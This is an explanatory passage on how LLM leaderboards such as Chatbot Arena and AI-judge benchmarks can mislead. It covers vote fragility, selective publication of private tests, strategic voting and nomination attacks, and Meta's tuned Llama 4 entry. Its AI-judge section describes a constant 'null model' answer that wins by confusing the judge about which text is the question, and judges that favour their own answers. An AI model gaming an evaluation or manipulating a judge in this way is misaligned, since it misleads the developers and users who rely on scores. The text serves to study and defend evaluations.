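| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is more robust because it has 80 carefully designed questions and, in one version, expert judges. But it also has only six models, so its top two may be further apart. The number of votes needed to swap the top two depends heavily on the gap between them, and the two GPT-4 versions had almost the same score.

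Near ties make any ranking fragile. If one model solves 400 of 500 programming tasks and another solves 398, removing three tasks that only the first one solved reverses their order. With the same method, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. The Arena result therefore shows that the data gave almost no reason to rank one of the two models above the other, not that the ranking was wrong.

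Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same set of Arena votes, they changed the leader by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Huang and colleagues changed it by removing only two. Neither search is certain to find the smallest number of votes needed to change the leader.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test to the models in 22nd and 23rd place. Reversing one vote was enough to put the lower model's score ahead, but they had to reverse 12 to put it ahead by more than the margins of error. Published margins therefore help prevent readers from reading too much into a rank, but 12 votes is still only 0.02% of the total.

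All these figures describe the worst case, in which someone picks the votes that affect the ranking most. Thirty random changes had almost no effect on the overall order. Losing a few votes by accident is therefore harmless, but a few well-chosen false votes could matter a great deal.

### Disagreement between voters

A fixed scoring program should give the same answer the same mark every time, but two people often vote differently. In LMSYS's check of early Arena votes, users agreed with experts in 72% to 83% of cases, slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other. LMSYS attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

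People agree less on matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Such votes can still measure the preference of a group. If 67% of people prefer one argument and 33% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A large enough sample could measure that 67% very accurately, but a third of the group would disagree with the result.

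### Preferences that go in circles

Disagreement can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose three users rank three models as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each of the three users is consistent. Yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

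*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates how likely such cycles are when people's rankings are random. Any three options then form a cycle with a probability of at least 1 in 18, and the chance of at least one cycle grows with the number of options, reaching at least 44% for 30 options. Real users agree with each other more than random rankings would, so we need actual votes to see how often cycles occur in practice.

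The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this on 15,001 early Arena votes between 32 models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was cyclic, meaning that no set of model strengths could produce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce 4.2% or more (p = 0.008).

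If A beat B and B beat C, a cyclic part of this size may only mean that A beat C by less than those two results predict. It doesn't show that users preferred C to A. The misfit was also small, so a single score per model still described most of the votes well. Xing suspects that voters notice some differences more easily than others, but points out that mixing different prompts and users could have the same effect.

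Even a mild inconsistency can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose A beats both B and C in 52.5% of votes, B beats C in 62.2%, and each pair has the same number of votes. Although A beats both opponents, the Bradley-Terry model places B about 12 points ahead of A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More votes in the same proportions would only make this result look more certain.

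Automatic benchmarks avoid cycles as long as they use one score. If A scores 82%, B 80% and C 78%, A must be ahead of C. Cycles can return when someone combines several measures by majority, ranking one model above another if it does better on most of them. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) combined measures such as accuracy, speed and output length this way, and found at least one cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. That count is generous, because the search tried every combination of three measures and needed only one cycle in each subject. Even so, a customer who wants an accurate, fast and brief model may find no clear winner.

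### What more data can cure

Running the same questions again averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the chance error from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in this example, so reducing it further requires adding questions.

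If the answer key is wrong or the memory limit is unfair, more runs only narrow the interval around a wrong score. An outsider who has the questions and the software can correct the score by repairing the test or matching the set-ups.

If a site can collect enough votes, it can separate models that users prefer to different degrees, but more votes do not remove the effect of careless voting. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that making 10% of votes random could move two of the three models it studied by five places. If a model wins 64% of careful votes and a tenth of all votes are random, its measured win rate settles at 62.6% however many people vote. Its rating lead then appears to be 90 points instead of 100. A site could filter out careless voters, but a careless vote is hard to tell from an honest difference of taste.

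More votes also can't reveal a difference that voters don't notice. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few voters notice. Xing proves that these cases cannot be told apart from the votes alone. If voters notice a difference only half as well, detecting it takes about four times as many votes. Giving voters more time or help with checking facts might help more than recruiting more voters.

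## How can a preference leaderboard be manipulated?

Chance and careless votes can put a model a few places too high on Arena, but a developer can also raise its model's rank deliberately. One way to do this without false votes is to test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one with the highest score.

### Publishing only the best score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was. They used records of 2 million votes and followed 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers worked at several universities and institutes and at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

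Arena's public records leave out private tests. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from universities. Some models may have named the wrong company, and Meta's count may be unusually high because it was preparing for a major release, Llama 4. Even so, private testing was common, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

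A company can inflate its model's score by testing many versions and publishing only the highest result. Suppose it tests 27 versions that all have a true score of 1,400 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. Chance will raise some scores and lower others, and the highest will be about 1,420 on average. Publishing only that score makes the model look about 20 points better than it is, which is more than the 15-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena in early September 2026. The average inflation is about 6 points with two equally good versions and about 15 with ten.

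More votes reduce this advantage because they reduce the standard error. For N equal versions, Singh and colleagues estimate it as

advantage = SE × sqrt(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and SE, the standard error, is about 347/sqrt(n) points after n votes. With 50 versions and 3,000 votes for each, the standard error is 6.3 points and the advantage is 17.7. The formula runs high, and would give 26 points instead of 20 in the example above. A more exact calculation for 50 versions gives about 14 points. Arena's own estimate, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, is around 11.

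In practice, developers test versions that differ, and the best one may really be better. Singh and colleagues also simulated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but the revised paper reports two different gains. The gain is about 100 points for ten versions in the summary of findings, and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and appendix. The larger figure is probably left over from the paper before it was revised, since Arena disputed a gain of more than 100 points in its reply. The abstract published at the AI conference NeurIPS gives neither figure.

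Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how different the researchers assume the versions to be. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 6.3. The variance of the measured scores is then 20² + 6.3², or about 440, and real differences account for 400 of it. About 91% of the best version's lead over the average version would therefore be real, and the rest luck. This supports Arena's argument that any large gain has to come from a better model, at least if "better" means that Arena's users prefer it. A developer that can enter only one version is still at a disadvantage, because it cannot find out which of its versions users like best.

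Arena's main reply is that the luck soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. In the example with 27 versions, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes per version. If the site adds 1,200 new votes to the first 1,200, the average advantage falls from 20 points to 10. After 10,800 new votes, it is 2 points. But by then the developer may already have advertised the higher rank.

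To warn readers, LMArena's leaderboard policy now labels a score "provisional" if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label stays until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes, and a developer that tests ten or fewer avoids it.

Singh and colleagues proposed limiting the number of private versions, such as to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena instead lets all developers test several versions, as far as its capacity allows, and publishes scores only for publicly available models.

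### Entering copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tested, on the site itself, how much luck affects a model's score. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly replied that the intervals around the two scores overlap, so the difference is within the expected error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the result also supports Singh and colleagues, because a developer could publish the 1,069 and withhold the 1,052. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

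A developer can also improve its chance of ranking first by openly entering several identical or nearly identical versions of a model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this strategy. Each version collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each company has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters three copies instead, there are 12 models, and its chance rises to 3 in 12, or 25%.

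The copies also become new opponents for the other models, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the extra chance outweighs this effect for any model that could realistically come first but isn't certain to.

They then simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on specialised rankings, such as those for programming and expert prompts, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. Models with many close rivals gained most, because a few points gained by chance moved them past several others. Such gains would mislead fewer readers if models with indistinguishable scores shared a rank, but Arena did not allow ties at the time.

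Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer also ranks its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers the higher score to match.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,520, the site lowers the second to 1,500. If the second scores lower than the first, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is the first copy's, so the second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a high score.

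The remedy can penalise an honest mistake, because if a developer ranks a weak model above a stronger one, the stronger model's score falls. One variant avoids this by ignoring the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate the two models. Developers could also use private tests to find out which of their models is best. Hays and colleagues point out that this gives no unfair advantage if the public score uses only fresh votes.

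### Unequal access to users

Private testing also gives a developer more data, because every version on the site receives prompts from users. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They argued that several of Arena's other practices favoured large companies too, and Arena answered each charge:

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
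|---|---|
| Only a few companies knew that they could test many versions in private. | The policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. Cohere tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. |
| Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the maximum for Allen AI, a non-profit lab. | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. |
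| Fully open-source models received less than 9% of the data. | Open models accounted for 40.9%. The researchers left out models such as Llama and Gemma. |
| The site silently withdrew 205 of 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. | The site will mark retired models clearly. |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate. | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it says little about Arena's own voters. |

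The dispute about open models is mostly about what counts as open. Anyone can download Llama and Gemma, but their licences are more restrictive than those of fully open-source models. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models like Llama and Gemma. These add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The 34% figure comes from two peaks, 52 of the 152 comparisons that the researchers collected on one day in January 2025 and 34 of 100 on a day in late February, just after Arena added OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Arena shows new models more often to collect enough votes on them, so these peaks do not reflect how often users normally saw a company's models.

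The researchers counted a model as silently withdrawn if it took part in ten or fewer comparisons on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Including the models it officially listed as withdrawn, Arena had withdrawn 80% of companies' closed models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Withdrawing a model from a leaderboard can distort the ranking if users' prompts later change. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of comparisons on the first kind but only 20% on the second, so D should have risen in the ranking when the second kind became more common. If the site had already withdrawn D, its score still reflected the earlier mix of tasks, and the other models were also ranked in the wrong order.

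The training experiment compared three versions of a small model trained with different amounts of Arena data. The version without any won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on Arena-style prompts, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their MMLU accuracy was almost the same, at 66.5% and 65.9%. The extra data therefore seems to have improved answers to the kind of prompts Arena users write without adding general knowledge. Arena is right that the experiment does not measure the effect on human votes. But users often repeat old prompts, and 7.3% of the study's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so past data could well help a model on the live site.

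### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, soon after the 27 private tests. A version of one model, Maverick, ranked second on Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), several testers reported that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms. Meta acknowledged that it had used an "experimental chat version" on Arena.

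Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Maverick, including the prompts, answers and votes. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, it fell from second place to fifth. Arena then added the standard version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the version they could download. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also promised to update its policies.

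Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained the models on test sets. He attributed their uneven quality on other platforms to early technical problems, and said those platforms needed several days to get their set-ups right.

The Decoder points out that the gaps between models' scores were often small, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. More votes would not have helped customers, because they needed a score for the standard version.

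Arena has defended using its data to tune models to suit voters. The Decoder quotes its view that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable when the company releases the version it tuned and people want the same qualities in everyday use that they reward in a vote. But Meta had released a different version for download from the one that did well with voters.

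### Why votes on other models matter

Votes on other models can also change a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing Arena's ranking method with the Borda count, a voting system used in some elections.

In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. The Bradley-Terry model, which turns Arena's votes into scores, works similarly. It chooses the models' strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models meets equally often, the model with the most wins gets the highest strength, just as the candidate with the most points wins a Borda count. On Arena some pairs meet more often than others, so the parallel is not exact, but a model's rank still depends on how it and its rivals do against the other models.

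Suppose 55 voters prefer B to A and 45 prefer A to B. With only these two candidates, B wins by 55 points to 45. Then candidate C joins:

| Voters | Their ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B, A, C | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| 45 | A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | | 145 | 110 | 45 |

A now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Every voter ranks A above C, but only 55 rank B above C, so adding C helps A more than B.

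Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways to exploit this kind of weakness, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models:

- In strategic voting, people who want to help model A vote dishonestly, even in comparisons without A. If they vote against one of A's close rivals, the rival's score falls and A may pass it.
- In strategic prompting, people vote honestly but choose prompts that suit A, such as prompts in a language that A handles unusually well.
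- In strategic nomination, someone enters extra copies of a model that A beats more easily than its rivals do, like C in the example.

The researchers looked for the largest rise that each method could produce:

| Method | Most that they added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Prompting | 10,000 prompts with votes | 15 places |
| Nomination | 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
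| Nomination and prompting combined | Both of the above | 45 places |

Most models rose much less, typically by one to seven places with nomination. When nomination was combined with prompting, only nine of the 55 rose by more than ten places. Models just below a group with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move, because a small gain in score took them past the whole group.

Adding models can change a ranking even if nobody intends to manipulate it. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without each developer's family of models. Including a family could move another model by one to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random could explain some of these changes, but not all.

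### Defences and their costs

Strategic voting works only if the voter can tell which models wrote the answers. Arena filters out answers that name the model, but the text can still reveal it. When Fleisig and colleagues selected the answers that seemed most likely to come from a given model, they were right more than 80% of the time for most of the open-weight models they tested. For three OpenAI models, they were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

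A site can make dishonest voting harder by blocking bots, requiring voters to log in, and looking for accounts whose votes keep helping the same model. It can also stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting, so that they can't simply wait for the model they want to help. These checks work less well against a large group of people or someone who votes honestly most of the time.

Strategic prompting is harder to detect because the votes are honest. A site could group similar prompts and weight each group equally, so that submitting many prompts in one language would have less effect. But it would have to choose the right groups. When the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language, strategic prompting could still raise a model by up to 14 places.

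The simplest defence against strategic nomination is to prevent developers from submitting many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried changing the Bradley-Terry calculation so that wins by strong models count for more. They first ranked the models by their head-to-head results, then gave each win by the model in place r a weight of

w = (1 - b) + b/r

where b controls how strong the adjustment is. At b = 0 every win counts equally, as usual. At b = 0.75 a win by the top model has a weight of 1, a win by the second model 0.625, and a win by the tenth 0.325. Wins by weak models, including added copies, therefore have less influence.

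With b at 0.75, the largest rise from nomination fell from 15 places to eight. The average of the models' best possible rises hardly changed, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the method mainly prevents extreme cases. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, reversing the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. A stronger adjustment, b = 1, did worse than b = 0.75 on both measures, with a largest rise of 12 places and an average of 4.39.

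### How realistic are the attacks?

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate the live site. Their results show how false votes, unbalanced prompts or added models would affect the ranking, but not whether Arena would notice and remove them. In the nomination experiment, they also assumed that the site would accept the copies and that the copies would perform exactly like the original model.

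Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, which gives it some protection. In the researchers' tests, the number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grew roughly in proportion to the total. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes in the set of 100,000, and the same share of 5 million would be about 100,000 votes. A determined group might still manage this, but it would be much harder to hide. Arena's programming and web search rankings have around 100,000 votes each, so they are closer to the experiment's conditions.

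Manipulating a leaderboard takes far fewer votes when the top models are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed which model ranked first in an early set of votes by adding only nine. But a manipulator gains little in such a case, because the top two models are already about equally popular. The change matters mainly because companies advertise first place and readers rarely check how narrow the lead is.

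### Who pays for the ranking

Arena now earns its revenue from the kind of companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses feedback from Arena's users to analyze models' performance in detail for AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Customers pay according to how much they use the service, so Arena needs them to keep using it.

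Investors also expect the business to grow. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

Arena has a conflict of interest because a large developer may spend more on its evaluations if it likes how the site treats its models. Arena also decides which models to show more often, how many private versions to accept and when to retire a model. As Singh and colleagues argued, all of these decisions can affect a ranking.

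Arena presents itself as independent. When it announced the new investment, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and that it was starting to take on that role. In its earlier reply to Singh and colleagues, it said that it applies the same testing policy to all developers. According to The Decoder, it also pointed out that its code and millions of user interactions are public.

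Public code lets outsiders check how Arena calculates its scores, but not whether paying customers get better treatment. Singh and colleagues' data can't show this either, because they end in April 2025, before the paid service began. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena regularly publish a list of every model it tests, how often users see each one, and which models it retires. If Arena also named its paying customers, outsiders could check whether those customers get more private tests or more votes than other developers.

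## Can an AI judge replace human voters?

A developer can rank models cheaply with an AI judge, using only a list of questions, the models' answers and another language model to compare them. It doesn't have to wait for votes or depend on Arena's decisions about which models to show. The ranking roughly matches Arena's when the models differ a lot in quality, but it is much less reliable when they are close.

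### Questions, a reference model and a judge

AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), shows the usual procedure. The model under test answers 805 fixed instructions, such as a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. A reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, has already answered the same instructions. For each one, an AI judge (also GPT-4 Turbo) reads the two answers without the models' names and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give 60%. The reference model would score 50% against itself.

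MT-Bench is older and, in its usual form, has no reference model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. GPT-4 marks each of the model's 160 answers out of ten, and the model's score is the average. The judge can also compare two models' answers directly.

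The prompts in Arena-Hard come from Arena's users. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts. A program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts had a low average number of them, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

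| Benchmark | Questions | The judge's task | Cost of judging one model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Mark each answer out of ten | $10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Choose between the model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compare the answer with an early GPT-4's on a five-point scale, in both orders | $20 |

Comparing each model only with a reference model reduces the number of judgments needed. To compare 18 models with each other on 500 questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, a judge would make 500 × 18 × 17, or 153,000, judgments. Using a reference takes about 18,000. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 18 models and found that most strong judges matched Arena's ranking about equally well with either method.

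### Cost and time

In 2024, a new model typically needed weeks or months to collect enough votes on Arena (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*). That is too slow for a developer comparing several versions of a model during training. An AI judge can start as soon as the answers are ready.

Judging has also become cheaper. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) measured costs of $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 judgments for ten judge set-ups. Arena-Hard needs 1,000 judgments per model, so at similar prices the cost of testing a model would fall from $20 to a few dollars or less. The cheapest judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, matched individual Arena votes as well as any other judge.

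Paying people to mark answers costs far more than using AI judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two AI judges to mark 2,000 answers. They estimated that people would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three people per answer, each taking two to three minutes and earning $25 an hour. Compared with Arena, an AI judge mainly saves time, because Arena's voters are unpaid.

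### Order of presentation

AI judges may prefer an answer because of its position. To measure this, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to a judge, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first for 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent for 23.8% and chose whichever came first for 75%.

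The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and count a win only if it chooses the same answer each time. This doubles the number of judgements, and a split verdict counts as a tie, which doesn't show which answer is better. AlpacaEval instead randomises the order, so that over hundreds of questions neither model gains much from its position.

Yang and colleagues provide an indirect measure for newer models. They had 20 models judge pairs of other models' answers that were about equally good, showing each pair in both orders. They named one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. A judge that ignored order would choose the target both times for about half the pairs, because it would pick the same answer in both orders, and that answer would be the target about half the time.

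Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the target both times for 42.2% of pairs, Grok-4-Fast for 33.7% and Kimi-K2-Thinking for 10.8%. Doubling these figures suggests that their verdicts were consistent for about 84%, 67% and 22% of pairs. These are rough estimates, since a judge that failed to answer in the required format would also score low. Near-equal answers are also the hardest to judge consistently, because a judge with no clear favourite has little except position to base its choice on. But they are common when a benchmark compares leading models.

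### Length

To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers with a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded version before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two.

As a judge, GPT-4 was resistant to repeated lists but still favored longer answers. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give detail.

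Their correction works much like Arena's style control. It estimates the probability that the model wins as

P = 1 / (1 + e^-(m + t + w × tanh(d)))

where m is the model's overall advantage over the reference, t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, d is the difference in length (in standard deviations) and w is the weight of length. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1, so extra length matters less and less.

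Suppose m and t are zero, so the two answers are equally good, and w is 0.8. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the model wins 65% of the time, and at two standard deviations it wins 68%. The length correction sets d to zero, which brings the win rate in this example back to 50%, and averages the results over all 805 instructions.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
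|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from detailed answers, but Claude 2.1's score still varied by 12 points. Part of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

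A developer could try to exploit the length correction by cutting answers short wherever its model does badly. The losses would then look like an effect of length, and the correction would raise the model's score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues limited how much weight the correction can give to length.

After a correction for answer length, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had favoured length even more than they did. One GPT-4 version that gave short answers rose 20 places in AlpacaEval's ranking.

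Arena-Hard similarly corrects for length, and also for formatting. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its uncorrected score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, while its corrected score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. All these results come from judges from 2023 and 2024, and newer judges may favour long answers to a different degree.

### Self-preference

If a judge often chooses its own answers, it may be biased or its answers may be better. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But each also favoured some other models, and the researchers had too little data to tell whether the higher win rates were due to self-preference.

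Yang and colleagues tried to separate bias from quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average marks were within 0.25 points. On the showerhead question, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around the showerhead, and the marks for their answers differed by 0.125.

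The researchers then measured

self-preference = share of pairs where the judge chose its own answer both times - share where it chose the target both times

with the second share taken from pairs of other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders for 74.1% of pairs and the target for 43.4%, so its self-preference was 0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer for only 19.3% of pairs and the target for 42.2%, which gives -0.229.

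Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three had scores near zero. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. A score near zero does not always mean that a model is a good judge. Llama-3.2-3B scored -0.001 because it almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, whoever had written them.

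The method's weak point is its reliance on AI judges to decide which answers are equally good. The two models' marks had a rank correlation of only 0.66. When three experts grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groups matched the AI labels for 79.8% of pairs. Some of the apparent self-preference could therefore be a correct judgment that the model's own answer was better.

Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on a majority of these criteria won. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Rubrics extend this idea by giving each task its own criteria.

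Another remedy is to combine judges from different companies. With GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, Arena-Hard placed OpenAI's models slightly higher than Arena's voters did and Anthropic's lower. Li and colleagues found that adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced this bias and raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.932 to 0.965. Combining judges helps only if their biases differ, because a bias they share, such as favouring long answers, would remain.

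### An answer that ignored the question

In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that an AI judge can give high scores to a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every question. One null model had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after length correction, while the best verified score for a real model was 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench. Its answer confused the judge about the layout of the comparison, so the judge misread which text was the question and which were the answers.

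Constant answers that only praised themselves or told the judge to choose them won less than 1% of the time. The length correction raised the successful attack's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its constant answer was short.

The judge in these tests was a GPT-4 version from November 2023. It is an open question whether the same answer would work on the judges of 2026. The general weakness remains, since Wang and colleagues (2026) list AI judges open to manipulation among their eight classes of fault in agent benchmarks. A person who read the constant answer would reject it at once, so checking a few winning answers by hand is an easy defence.

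### Agreement on single answers

Early results suggested that AI judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and human experts chose the same answer in 85% of cases, and two experts did so in 81%. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With those included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

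Many of these comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models performed similarly and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better.

Lushtaku and colleagues tested newer judges on English-language Arena votes between 20 newer models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

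kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

The judges' kappas ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.17 means that judge and voter agree about 58.5% of the time, and the 85% agreement on MT-Bench would be a kappa of 0.70.

The judges' low scores are partly due to disagreement among human voters. When the researchers voted on 200 English and French comparisons that had already been voted on, their kappa with the original voters was only 0.2. Another person would therefore also have trouble predicting an Arena vote between two strong models, because so much depends on the voter's taste.

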